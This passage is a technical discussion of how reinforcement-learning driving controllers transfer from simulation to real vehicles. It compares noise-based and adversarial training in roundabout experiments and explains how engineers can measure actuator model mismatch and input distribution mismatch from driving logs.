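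The noise could also have helped by making the controller more cautious, even if it didn't resemble the mismatch. A controller trained with unreliable inputs may learn to leave larger margins, which help whether the brakes are late or the inputs are unfamiliar. Jang and colleagues added both kinds of noise together, so their experiment can't distinguish these explanations. They leave for future work whether both kinds are necessary, how much noise to add, and whether an adversary would help.

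### Replacing random noise with an adversary

Chalaki and colleagues trained seven controllers: one without noise, three with Gaussian noise and three against an adversary. Within each set of three, one controller had disturbed inputs, one had disturbed commands and one had both. The IDM baseline was the eighth condition.

The adversary is a second neural network that trains alongside the controller. At each step it outputs a set of disturbances, and its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. Training thus searches for a solution to

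max over π, min over α, of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where π is the controller and α is the adversary. Whenever the controller has a weakness, the adversary earns more by exploiting it, and the controller then earns more by correcting it. Once training is over, the engineers discard the adversary and put only the controller on the vehicle.

The full adversary has 22 outputs. Two alter the leaders' accelerations, and the other 20 alter the inputs that give the leaders' positions and speeds and the distances of vehicles from the merge points. Each output lies between −3 and 1, and the program multiplies it by 0.1, so a disturbance can range from −0.3 to +0.1.

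An adversary can push in the same direction at every step, which independent noise almost never does. In the example with weak brakes, an adversary that added 0.1 m/s² to the commanded acceleration for ten seconds would leave the car 1 m/s too fast. In principle, training with an adversary therefore prepares the controller better for persistent actuator errors than training with small Gaussian noise does.

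A controller trained against an adversary learns to withstand that particular adversary, which may differ from anything on the real vehicle. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky (2020) showed on simulated robots that training against one adversary does not consistently make a controller robust to changed dynamics, and that a new adversary can easily exploit the trained controller. Vinitsky, who co-wrote both roundabout papers, recommends training against adversaries drawn at random from a population.

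### Results with random traffic

For these trials, Chalaki and colleagues released the cars at random times, so the two groups no longer met in the same way each time. The table compares the four controllers trained without an adversary with the one whose adversary disturbed only the inputs. Time saved is relative to the IDM baseline, which averaged about 23.6 s, as inferred from the other times and percentages. A negative figure means traffic was slower than the baseline.

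| Training | Trials | Average time | Time saved | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 32 | 22.8 s | 3.5% | 0 |
| Gaussian noise on inputs | 18 | 23.0 s | 2.6% | 0 |
| Gaussian noise on commands | 37 | 23.1 s | 2.4% | 0 |
| Gaussian noise on both | 26 | 25.8 s | −9.2% | 0 |
| Adversary on inputs | 26 | about 21.3 s | 9.6% | 10 |

The controller trained without noise outperformed all three trained with Gaussian noise. It did not crash in 32 trials, although that result is consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 9 percent. Adding Gaussian noise to both inputs and commands during training had worked in the first experiment, but here it made traffic slower than it was with no learned vehicles.

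The controller trained with an adversary on inputs alone saved the most time of any condition but crashed in 10 of its 26 trials, so ranking the controllers by travel time alone would put an unsafe one first. It accelerated unusually fast, and the crashes were between the two leaders, both of which it controlled.

Chalaki and colleagues emphasize the controller whose adversary disturbed both inputs and commands. About 30 percent of its trials had an average travel time between 15 and 20 s, compared with 15 percent for the baseline. Its average speed was close to the baseline's but varied less from trial to trial. With small groups, the adversarially trained controllers also seemed to merge the two streams by alternating cars from each side, which nobody had programmed them to do. They conclude that adversarial training considerably improves stability and robustness. That may be fair for the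 controller trained with both kinds of disturbance, but the ten crashes show that it is not true of adversarial training in general.

### Why the experiments disagree about Gaussian noise

Chalaki and colleagues changed the traffic, the vehicle limits, the reward, the training algorithm and the noise between the first experiment and the second.

| | Jang and colleagues | Chalaki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
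| Training algorithm | Trust Region Policy Optimization | Proximal Policy Optimization |
| Maximum speed in simulation | 15 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Maximum braking | 1 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Northern group in training | 3 vehicles | 2 to 5 vehicles |
| Western group in training | 4 vehicles | 2 to 8 vehicles |
| Release of vehicles in the test | fixed order and positions | random times |
| Penalties in the reward | stopping, crawling | stopping, crawling, jerky driving, speeding |
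| Gaussian noise on commands | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise on rescaled inputs | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.1, none on group lengths |

Several of these changes could explain why the controller trained without noise stopped crashing. The vehicle limits are an obvious candidate. A car that brakes at 1 m/s² from 15 m/s needs 112.5 m to stop, while one that brakes at 3 m/s² from 8 m/s needs less than 11 m. With such a short stopping distance, a controller that misjudges a merge has a much better chance of recovering.

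Although this controller trained without added noise, the random group sizes exposed it to many combinations of northern and western traffic, and it received the length of each approaching group as an additional input. Its training was therefore already a form of domain randomization, unlike the noiseless training of the first experiment.

The penalty on jerky driving may also have helped. It applies to the variance of the last ten commands, so it favors gradual changes, which make a delay less harmful. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that jerky motion can be the best choice for a drone under idealized flight dynamics, but that it strains the rotors of a real drone and transfers poorly to aircraft with different inertia or thrust.

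Training with Gaussian noise on both inputs and commands may have given a poor result because the command noise was five times larger than before. Its standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² is half the maximum acceleration, and a controller trained with it may hold a group back for longer than necessary when the cars respond accurately. But command noise of the same size reduced performance only slightly when used alone, and the large drop appeared only when the inputs were noisy as well.

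### Does each kind of noise answer one mismatch?

Jang and colleagues tried the two kinds of noise only in combination, and the combination improved on noiseless training. This is consistent with the explanation that both mismatches limited the controllers on the testbed and each kind of noise dealt with one of them. If so, either kind alone should also improve on noiseless training, and the combination should do better than either alone. The experiments didn't test this, and the results would look the same if one kind of noise had produced the whole improvement.

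Chalaki and colleagues tried all the combinations, and the results did not follow the predicted order. Controllers trained with either kind of Gaussian noise alone saved about one percentage point less time than the one trained without noise. With randomly timed traffic, the differences are only 0.2 or 0.3 s, too small to rank the three controllers, so they show no benefit from either kind of noise but no clear harm. The controller trained with both kinds was 3 s slower than the one trained without noise.

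The explanation could still be right if the noise was the wrong size, but the larger command noise should have prepared the controller better for persistent errors. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the noise leaves a vehicle at least 1 m/s faster than it would otherwise be after ten seconds of braking in about a quarter of ten-second stretches, compared with one in 1,300 in the first experiment. The controller therefore had far more practice with weak brakes, but did not measurably benefit. The most plausible way to keep the explanation is to suppose that model mismatch was no longer causing much trouble, perhaps because speeds were lower, brakes were stronger and commands were smoother.

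The crashes with the input adversary are harder to reconcile with it. Training with disturbed inputs should have made this controller more robust to domain mismatch, but it was the dangerous one. One possible reason is that the adversary could lower a reading by three times as much as it could raise one. If it usually understated the distances to the merge points, the controller may have learned that vehicles were farther from those points than the readings indicated. Given accurate readings from the cameras, the controller would then have expected room that didn't exist, so the training would have created a domain mismatch. This is speculation, but a record of the adversary's disturbances during training would settle it.

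Experiments elsewhere suggest that noise on commands may be a poor substitute for altered dynamics. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) disturbed the observations, actions and dynamics of simulated systems separately. Their controllers were more robust to disturbed actions than to disturbed observations or dynamics. A controller can therefore tolerate noisy commands and still do badly when the dynamics change.

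Training with noisy inputs can also be a poor way to prepare a controller for them. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 study of the cart-pole task, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Controllers trained with observation noise did worse than those trained without it at every noise level tested. The 2022 study may well be the work of Glossop and colleagues, so the two findings can't be counted as independent. Balancing a pole is also very different from merging traffic, but the result fits the second roundabout experiment better than the first.

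Testing disturbances one at a time can also mislead. In *NavRL++* (2026), a study of robot navigation, a controller trained in a clean simulator lost about 1 to 3 percent of its success rate when it faced input noise, latency or disturbed control separately. When it faced all the tested disturbances together, which also included perception failures, it lost more than 10 percent, and more than 15 percent among dense obstacles. The controller faced these disturbances only after training, so the result doesn't directly measure the value of training with noise. But it means that a controller can pass separate tests for model mismatch and domain mismatch and still struggle on a vehicle that has both.

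Designers still use the two kinds of noise together. The drone project mentioned above adds 2 percent noise to measured positions, and 5 percent noise to the simulated movement to imitate inaccurate control and wind. The roundabout results give reason to train a noiseless controller for comparison and to count crashes separately from travel time, though they don't show that combining the two kinds of noise is a mistake.

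Neither experiment varied the mismatch. Within each experiment, every controller ran on the same cars with the same cameras, so readers cannot tell from a better travel time which mismatch the training had addressed. A direct test would train several networks with each kind of noise and run them on cars with a known extra actuator delay, then on cars with normal actuators and a known input error. If each kind of noise addresses one mismatch, training with command noise should help most against the delay, and training with input noise should help most against the input error.

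## Measuring each mismatch from driving logs

An engineer with logs from both the vehicle and the simulator can measure model mismatch and domain mismatch separately, which isn't possible with only travel times and crash counts.

### What to record

At every control step, both logs need:

- the inputs exactly as the network received them, after rescaling
- the network's command, and the command that went to the actuators after any safety rule
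- the measured response, such as acceleration, steering angle and brake pressure
- the state of the vehicle, if possible from instruments other than the controller's own sensors
- the time of each entry, from a single clock

The measured response is easy to leave out of a driving log. The small racing car in *Race to Recovery* (2026) had no steering feedback, so its actuator parameters were the least certain part of the simulator. The electric car in *Physics-Informed Neural State-Space Modeling of Battery-Electric Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) recorded commanded and actual values for its motor, brakes and steering. Some of the recorded brake pressure matched no command because the car's auto-hold function was applying the brakes.

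Measuring instruments have delays too. In *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026), retrieving a small vehicle's position from a motion-capture system took 8 to 9 ms on average. This delay hardly mattered at the vehicle's speed of about 0.5 m/s, but at 15 m/s it would put the car about 13 cm from its recorded position.

### Comparing commands with responses

The simplest check is to plot the command and the response on the same axes. If the response has the same shape as the command but is smaller, the actuator is too weak. A response shifted to the right indicates a delay, and a flat top indicates a limit. In *Planner-Controller Interaction*, the real vehicle exceeded its commanded speeds, while the simulated one matched them exactly.

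Sending the same recorded commands to the vehicle and the simulator is better still. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this with a small model car, repeating each test five times. Averaged over three steering commands in each direction, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 m to the left and 1.14 m to the right, while the simulated car's was 0.98 m both ways. The simulated radius was therefore 45 percent too small for left turns and 14 percent too small for right turns, so testing only right turns would have missed the larger error.

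The braking test shows why the starting conditions have to match. The simulated car stopped in about 0.16 m and the real one in 0.18 m, but the simulated car started about a third slower, and a slower car needs less distance to stop. The shorter distance therefore doesn't show that the simulated brakes were stronger.

Comparing several logged channels can reveal an error that would be hidden if only one were checked. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares real and simulated J-turns, in which a reversing car spins around to face forward. The simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak lateral acceleration but only about a tenth of the real peak roll. In a real vehicle, more lateral acceleration produces more roll, so scaling down the simulated cornering forces to match the real acceleration would have made the roll even less accurate.

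### Step tests

In ordinary driving, commands change constantly, so a delay is hard to distinguish from a weak response. A step test avoids this by changing one command suddenly and holding it. On a closed, level track, the engineer drives at a steady speed, commands a fixed deceleration or steering angle, and records the response until it settles.

Many actuators roughly follow

response(t) = K × command × [ 1 − e^(−(t − θ)/τ) ] for t > θ,

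where θ is the delay before anything happens, τ is the time constant, which describes how gradually the response builds up, and K is the gain, the fraction of the command that the actuator finally delivers. Suppose the engineer commands a deceleration of 2 m/s². The car begins to slow after 0.2 s, reaches 1 m/s² at 0.5 s and settles at 1.6 m/s².

| Quantity | How to read it from the plot | In this test |
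|---|---|---|
| Delay θ | time from the command to the first response | 0.2 s |
| Time constant τ | further time to reach 63 percent of the final value | 0.3 s |
| Gain K | final value divided by the command | 0.8 |

Steps of other sizes reveal the actuator's limits. If an actuator follows the formula, its response takes equally long to reach 63 percent of its final value for large and small steps. If it has a maximum rate of change, large steps take longer. Very small steps reveal any dead zone, and very large steps reveal the maximum response. Each test should include both directions, because brakes may release more slowly than they engage. Repeating the tests later is also worthwhile, because real dynamics change with battery level and tire wear, as *Race to Recovery* notes.

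*Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2021) used a step test to find the time constant of a simulated Toyota Prius's steering. The same test works on both a simulator and a real vehicle, so the two sets of values can be compared.

The formula doesn't fit every actuator. *Drifting in the Future* (2026) describes a real car whose steering overshot the commanded angle when the command changed quickly, which the formula cannot reproduce. The steering needed a second-order model, in which the response can overshoot its target and return. The paper also measures delay without a step, by comparing the timing of peaks in the command and the response. Delay averaged 140 ms for steering and 280 ms for engine torque, so a single delay could not fit both.

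Other differences can look like actuator delay if the speed isn't constant. In *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), a six-wheeled machine began one turn noticeably later than its simulated version. Actuator delay caused part of the lag. The rest arose because the simulated machine accelerated slightly faster and took less time to reach the speed at which it was due to turn.

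### The steering response of a test vehicle

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers to keep or change lanes on a straight three-lane road. In their simulator, the steering followed every command perfectly. In tests on a real vehicle, they observed that its steering response caused much of the model mismatch. They add that engineers often adjust the limits on steering angle and rate in a vehicle's low-level controller, so a software update alone could change the mismatch.

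To approximate the vehicle, Ma and colleagues built a simulation in which the steering could change by at most 4.5° per 0.05 s step. The controller can command any angle from −20° to 20°. In training, the steering could swing from one extreme to the other in a single step, but with the limit this takes nine steps, or 0.45 s. At the starting speed of 10 m/s, the car travels 4.5 m in that time.

They then tested their controllers in this simulation, with random disturbances added, rather than on the vehicle. Many of the controllers trained against an adversary left the road more often than the ordinary controller, though one variant did better. So although the steering problem was observed on a real vehicle, the evidence about which training copes with it comes from a simulated rate limit. A step test on the vehicle would have shown whether its steering also had a delay or a weak gain, which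 a rate limit doesn't represent.

### One-step prediction error

Step tests examine one actuator at a time under controlled conditions. To check the simulator against an ordinary drive, the engineer sets it to a logged state, gives it the logged command, runs it for one step and compares the result with the next logged state:

error = real next state − predicted next state.

The engineer then resets the simulator to the next logged state and repeats the calculation for the whole drive.

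Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s when its controller commands a deceleration of 2 m/s². The simulator applies the command immediately, so it predicts that the car will lose 0.2 m/s in each 0.1 s step. The real brakes respond after 0.2 s and then deliver 80 percent of the commanded deceleration.

| Time | Real speed | Predicted next speed | Real next speed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 15.00 m/s | 14.80 m/s | 15.00 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
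| 0.1 s | 15.00 m/s | 14.80 m/s | 15.00 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 15.00 m/s | 14.80 m/s | 14.84 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 14.84 m/s | 14.64 m/s | 14.68 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| 0.4 s | 14.68 m/s | 14.48 m/s | 14.52 m/s | 0.04 m/s |

The large errors last for two steps after the command changes, which indicates a delay of 0.2 s. The remaining error of 0.04 m/s is 20 percent of the predicted change, which indicates a gain of 0.8. If the engineer had replayed all five commands without resetting the simulator, the two speeds would have differed by 0.52 m/s at the end. That total helps in judging how far a simulated drive departs from the real one, but it doesn't separate the effect of the delay from that of the weak gain.

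Sorting the errors from a long drive by command, speed, road slope and time since the last change of command reveals such patterns. These patterns are the starting point for fitting the simulator to the vehicle. The engineer should calculate errors in the motion of other cars separately. For the driver behind, for example, the engineer can compare the acceleration predicted by the Intelligent Driver Model with the driver's actual acceleration.

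Sensor noise can hide a mismatch in a single step. If the random error in each speed reading has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the error in the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.07 m/s, which is larger than the 0.04 m/s effect of the weak brakes. Averaging over one second of steady braking reduces the noise to about 0.007 m/s. Persistent sensor errors don't average out, and the engineer may mistake them for errors in the dynamics. The logged state must also include any commands still waiting to take effect, or a simulator that models the delay correctly will appear to be wrong.

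A large error can have little effect on the policy's reward. The exact expression from *Approximate Planning* weights each error by how much it changes V_sim, the reward the policy would go on to collect in the simulator. Many policy gradient programs train a second network to estimate V_sim. The difference between its outputs for the real and predicted next states gives a rough measure of each error's effect, although the estimate is unreliable for states that never occurred in simulation.

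### What correlation measures miss

Some studies compare the real and simulated signals as a whole and report one number for their similarity. García Daza, Izquierdo and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-real transfer and reality gap modeling in model predictive control*, used two such measures. The Pearson correlation coefficient,

ρ = E[ (X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y) ] / (σ_X σ_Y),

subtracts each signal's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and measures how closely the two then rise and fall together. Maximum normalized cross-correlation shifts one signal in time until the sum of the products XY is largest, then divides that sum by the larger of ΣX² and ΣY². Both equal 1 for identical signals.

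Suppose the real steering angle swings between −3° and 3° every four seconds. The table shows how three errors in the simulated angle affect the measures over a long drive. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference.

| Simulated steering angle | Pearson | Cross-correlation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| twice as large | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.1° |
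| 3° too high throughout | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3.0° |
| half a second late | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.6° |

Pearson correlation misses errors in gain and constant offsets. It registers a delay only if the signal changes quickly. If each steering cycle took 20 seconds, as on a gently winding road, a half-second delay would leave the coefficient at 0.99. Cross-correlation misses the delay because it shifts the signals to align them. The root-mean-square error registers all three errors but doesn't distinguish between them.

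García Daza and colleagues drove an automated Citroën C4 around a 3 km circuit in real traffic and a simulated Toyota Prius around a virtual copy of the circuit. They used model predictive control, not a learned controller. This method repeatedly plans a few moves ahead with a model of the car and carries out the first. The real and simulated front tire angles had a Pearson coefficient of at least 0.99 in every curve and roundabout, and their cross-correlation ranged from 0.84 to 0.93. They conclude that the steering control was the same in both environments.

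The angles don't support that conclusion. In the tightest curve, the real angle was about 3.5° and the simulated one was between 5.0° and 6.4°, depending on how the controller spaced its planning points, yet the Pearson coefficient was 0.99. Cross-correlation should have reflected the difference. If the angles are root-mean-square values, as the study calls them, its formula can't give more than 0.55 for the larger gap, but the published value is 0.86. The study also calls the angles peak values, so they may be those instead, but the coefficients alone aren't enough to reconstruct the comparison.

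Correlation can also fall when the simulator becomes more accurate in absolute terms. With evenly spaced planning points, the car's distance from the lane center in the first curve was 0.35 m in reality and 0.19 m in simulation, and the correlation was 0.96. With uneven spacing, the distances were 0.06 m and 0.02 m, so the gap shrank from 0.16 m to 0.04 m, but the correlation dropped to 0.50. The controller had removed most of the error caused by the curve, and much of what remained came from small irregularities that differ from drive to drive.

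Both signals also came from closed-loop driving on the same road. Any controller that stays in its lane must steer at the same bends, so a high correlation partly reflects the shape of the road. One-step errors are more informative because they compare responses to the same command from the same state.

### Comparing real inputs with training inputs

To measure domain mismatch, the engineer needs a sample of the training inputs, which policy gradient programs usually discard. If nobody saved them, the engineer can get a good substitute by running the finished controller in its training simulator with the same randomization. Checking the minimum, maximum and histogram of each input first will often reveal a wrong unit or a faulty sensor.

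The Wasserstein distance summarizes the difference between two distributions in one number. If each distribution were a pile of sand, it would be the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. For a single input and samples of equal size, *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) gives a simple way to calculate it by sorting both samples, pairing their values in order, and averaging the absolute differences between the pairs.

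Take four gaps from training and four from each of two real drives:

| | Sorted gaps | Differences from training | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20, 25, 30, 35 m | | |
| Drive A | 23, 28, 33, 38 m | 3, 3, 3, 3 m | 3 m |
| Drive B | 20, 25, 30, 47 m | 0, 0, 0, 12 m | 3 m |

The distance is in the units of the input, and a small shift gives a small distance, so it also works for model mismatch. *SPiDR* (2025) uses it to compare the simulator's distribution of next states with the real one. If a car ends up a centimeter from its predicted position, the distance is one centimeter, which avoids the simulation lemma's problem with exact predictions.

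Drives A and B have the same distance from training, but only drive B contains an input far outside the training range. With more data, such an input has little effect on the distance. Suppose training included closing speeds of up to 5 m/s, and a real log of 1,000 readings matches the training sample except that five readings are 15 m/s instead of 5 m/s. The distance is 0.05 m/s. A sensor that always reads 0.1 m/s too high would produce twice that distance, although the five readings are the ones that may precede a crash.

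When a controller has several inputs, the engineer must first put them on a common scale, because meters can't be added to meters per second. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning* then calculates a distance for each input separately and averages the results. This is quick, but it ignores how the inputs combine. Suppose half of the training inputs have a gap of 8 m with no closing speed, and half have a gap of 40 m with a closing speed of 6 m/s. If half of the real inputs pair the 8 m gap with the 6 m/s closing speed, and half pair the 40 m gap with none, both separate distances are zero. Yet in half of the real inputs a collision is 1.3 s away, a situation absent from training. A Wasserstein distance calculated on whole inputs would be above zero.

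The engineer can find rare inputs by measuring the distance from each real input to its nearest neighbor in the training sample, then inspecting the inputs with the largest distances. Measuring the same distances for simulated drives left out of that sample shows how large they normally are.

### Variable speed limits on Interstate 24

*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured domain mismatch for a controller in daily use. Every 30 seconds, the controller chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each of 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24. Its five inputs for each sign are the limit intended for the next sign downstream, and the average speed and occupancy (the share of time that vehicles cover a sensor) at both the sign's own sensor and the next one upstream.

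The researchers trained the controller in simulation on a seven-mile stretch with eight signs and deployed it without further training. A rule called invalid action masking stops the controller from choosing a speed limit more than 10 mph above the one intended for the next sign downstream, so drivers approaching congestion see the limit fall in small steps. Other rules can then override the chosen limit, for example to keep it close to the actual speed of traffic.

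To measure the mismatch, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 inputs from each of ten simulated runs and 1,000 from the westbound peak hour on each of ten randomly chosen days. They calculated the Wasserstein distance between every pair of these 20 samples. The simulated runs were very close to one another, while the real days differed more because traffic changes from day to day. The distances between simulated runs and real days were larger still, so daily variation doesn't explain the whole mismatch.

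The simulated runs came from the 17-mile test scenarios, not the shorter training scenario. The distances therefore measure how far real traffic was from the simulator's test traffic, and only indirectly how far it was from the training distribution.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the controller was robust to the mismatch. They base this on the share of its decisions that the later rules left unchanged, from a record of 8.9 million decisions between March 8 and April 24, 2024. The figures here exclude ten signs with lower maximum limits, where one of the rules often intervened for reasons unrelated to the controller's inputs.

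| Direction | All hours | Peak hour |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound | 98.4% | 93.1% |
| Eastbound | 97.5% | 86.6% |

These percentages show that the controller kept producing acceptable limits on inputs unlike those in the simulator. They don't measure whether traffic moved faster or crashes became rarer, which the researchers leave to later analysis. Masking takes place before the count, so a decision that the mask changed still counts as the controller's own. Overrides were four to five times as common in the peak hour as over the whole day, but the researchers didn't test whether overrides were more common on the days whose inputs differed most from the simulator's.

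This controller also has an easier task than one that drives a car. Its designers assumed in training that only 5 percent of drivers would obey the signs, so a poorly chosen speed limit has little effect on the traffic it observes next. If a car's controller brakes too gently, the error affects the car's motion within a second.

### Judging the size of a distance

A Wasserstein distance has no universal threshold, but it can be compared with the distances between real days. If the simulator is no further from a typical day than other days are, its inputs represent that day about as well as a log from another day would. This comparison requires more than one real drive.

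Chance can produce some difference between any two groups of drives. *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) accounts for this with a permutation test on 18 simulated and 18 real trials. The test shuffles the labels "simulated" and "real" 100,000 times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the original groups. An engineer with ten simulated runs and ten real days can do the same by shuffling the labels of whole runs and days. Consecutive readings within a drive are nearly alike, so shuffling the labels of individual readings would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

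Even a distance well beyond daily variation doesn't mean the controller will fail. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, warns that a shift in the inputs may leave the result of a driving test unchanged, while an aggregate distance may miss a discrepancy that changes the result. For example, a small timing error can matter when a car is close to the point where it must brake. The engineer therefore has to check how the controller responds to the unfamiliar inputs. Experiments that swap simulated and real parts can then show whether those responses caused a failure.

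### Camera images

Distances between raw inputs work badly for images. Moving a camera slightly to one side changes almost every pixel without changing what the controller should do, while a distant pedestrian can change what it should do but occupies only a few pixels. Engineers therefore pass the images through a trained neural network and compare its internal features, the intermediate numbers it calculates. These depend more on shapes and textures than on single pixels.

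In their model-car study, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco used VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, to compare real and simulated images of the same obstacles. The average feature distance was 17.4 for fully simulated images and 4.6 for real camera images with simulated obstacles inserted. These distances have no physical unit, so they are useful only for comparisons made with the same network.

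The Fréchet inception distance is the usual choice for comparing large sets of images that don't show the same scenes. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each set and calculates a form of Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. In the 2026 review, 18 of the 235 studies used this measure or a closely related one.

A general-purpose network may respond to different image details than the controller does. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that real and synthetic inputs can look alike and still produce different features inside a driving network. The controller's own features are therefore a better basis for comparison, and its commands are better still because differences in them can affect how the car moves. For example, an engineer might find that a real image and a simulated image of the same scene lead to steering commands two degrees apart.

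## Finding which mismatch caused a failure

An engineer who measures both mismatches after a crash will usually find both, because no simulator predicts a vehicle's motion perfectly and real inputs nearly always differ somewhat from the training inputs. The engineer can't tell from the size of a one-step error or a Wasserstein distance whether that mismatch contributed to the crash. For example, the speed-limit controller on Interstate 24 kept choosing acceptable limits on inputs unlike those in its simulator.

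The cause of a failure is harder to find in closed-loop driving, because brakes that respond late can lead to unfamiliar inputs, and a wrong command can expose errors in the simulated dynamics. The engineer can search the log for the first thing that went wrong, then swap simulated and real parts to see which swap changes the result.

### The first departure in the log

An engineer can compare the real drive with a simulated drive that has the same starting conditions, and begin the search at the first moment when the difference between them exceeds the variation among repeated real drives. The table shows a log from the car described earlier, whose brakes act late and weakly, as it starts braking 60 m from a stopped queue.

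| Time | Distance to queue | Real speed | Simulated speed | Commanded deceleration | Actual deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 57.0 m | 15.0 m/s | 14.4 m/s | 3 m/s² | 0 |
| 1.0 s | 45.3 m | 13.8 m/s | 12.0 m/s | 3 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| 3.1 s | 21.6 m | 8.8 m/s | 5.7 m/s | 1 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| 4.0 s | 14.5 m | 7.4 m/s | 3.0 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
| 6.2 s | 0 m | 5.6 m/s | 0 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |

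The real car departed from the simulated one in the first half-second, when it failed to slow because its brakes had not yet responded. The controller's inputs were still similar to those in training, and it commanded more than the 1.9 m/s² of deceleration needed to stop from 15 m/s within 60 m. An engineer who works backward from the crash may miss this and blame domain mismatch, because the commanded deceleration dropped after 3 s, when the controller was responding to a combination of speed and distance that never occurred in training.

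For any first departure, the engineer should check the input, the command and the vehicle's response.

| Input | Command | Vehicle's response | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| familiar and accurate | reasonable | differs from the simulator's | model mismatch |
| unfamiliar or inaccurate | wrong | matches the simulator's | domain mismatch |
| familiar and accurate | wrong | matches the simulator's | poor training or a poor reward |
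| unfamiliar | reasonable | matches the simulator's | none yet, so keep looking |

A controller that gives a wrong command for a familiar, accurate input should fail in the simulator too, so the engineer can confirm this case without the vehicle.

The first departure may not be enough to cause the crash by itself. In this example, the car would still have stopped in time if the controller had held its command, so the late brakes and the weak command were both necessary for the crash. The first departure can also be a small error that had no effect on the outcome. A log records only what happened, so finding out what would have happened with better brakes or inputs takes an experiment.

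### The substitution test

In a substitution test, the engineer runs the same controller with all four combinations of simulated or real inputs and simulated or real dynamics. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Simulated dynamics | Real dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated inputs** | 95% | 85% |
| **Real inputs** | 80% | 50% |

Real inputs alone lower the success rate by 15 points, and real dynamics alone lower it by 10. If these losses simply added up, the controller would succeed in 70 percent of drives with both. It succeeds in only 50 percent, a joint loss of 45 points, so

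interaction = 45 − 15 − 10 = 20 points.

Neither cause alone accounts for these 20 points. If the two kinds of failure are assumed to occur independently, the expected success rate is 95 × (80/95) × (85/95), or about 72 percent, which gives almost the same answer.

Two errors can interact when they use up the same safety margin. For example, the simulated car starts braking 45 m from a queue and stops with 7.5 m to spare. If its distance reading is 0.3 s old, it starts braking 4.5 m late and stops 3 m from the queue. Brakes that respond 0.3 s late have the same effect. With both delays, the car starts slowing 9 m late and hits the queue at 3 m/s. Neither delay alone causes a crash here, so the crash is due entirely to their interaction.

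The interaction affects how much a repair appears to achieve. In the invented example, correcting only the inputs would raise the success rate by 35 points, from 50 to 85 percent, and correcting only the dynamics would raise it by 30, to 80 percent. These gains add up to 65 points, although the two mismatches together lower the success rate by only 45, because either repair also removes the loss from the interaction, which is then counted twice. An engineer who sees a large improvement from one repair may wrongly conclude that the other mismatch was harmless.

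Two errors can partly cancel each other. A sensor that makes every gap look too short causes the controller to brake early, which compensates for brakes that respond late. The loss from both errors together is then smaller than the sum of the losses from each alone, and correcting only the sensor could cause crashes.

Estimating an interaction takes many drives because the estimate combines the random errors of all four success rates. With 20 drives in each combination, the standard error of the interaction in this example is about 17 points, so an apparent interaction of 20 points could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 10 points takes about 59 drives in each combination.

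The test identifies which simulator inaccuracy led to a failure, but correcting it may not be the only useful repair. With simulated sensors and real brakes, the car in the log above would still reach the unfamiliar combination of speed and distance, and its controller would still brake too gently. An engineer relying on the test would therefore attribute the crash entirely to the dynamics, even though training the controller on that combination could also have prevented it. To check for this, the engineer can add the measured brake response to the simulator, restart the drive at the 3 s mark and hold the command at 3 m/s². If the car then stops in time, the controller's response contributed to the crash.

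### A model car in four set-ups

In their 2025 model-car study, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two driving systems in four set-ups between pure simulation and the real world.

| Set-up | Inputs | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | simulated | real |
| Mixed reality | real, with simulated objects inserted | real |
| Real world | real | real |

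In the second and third set-ups, motion-capture cameras measured the real car's position about 100 times a second, and the simulator generated what the car's sensors would detect from that position. The simulated inputs therefore changed as the car moved, which kept the control loop closed. The researchers ran the driving software on the same workstation in every set-up to keep computing delays comparable.

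One driving system was an end-to-end network that turned camera images directly into commands. The other was a modular system that located obstacles with LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with light), planned a path around them and followed it. The end-to-end network had learned from about 50 laps of real driving, so simulated images, not real ones, were unfamiliar to it. The modular system used no learned model to find obstacles. The study therefore doesn't measure how well simulation-trained controllers transfer, but it does show how to separate the causes of a failure.

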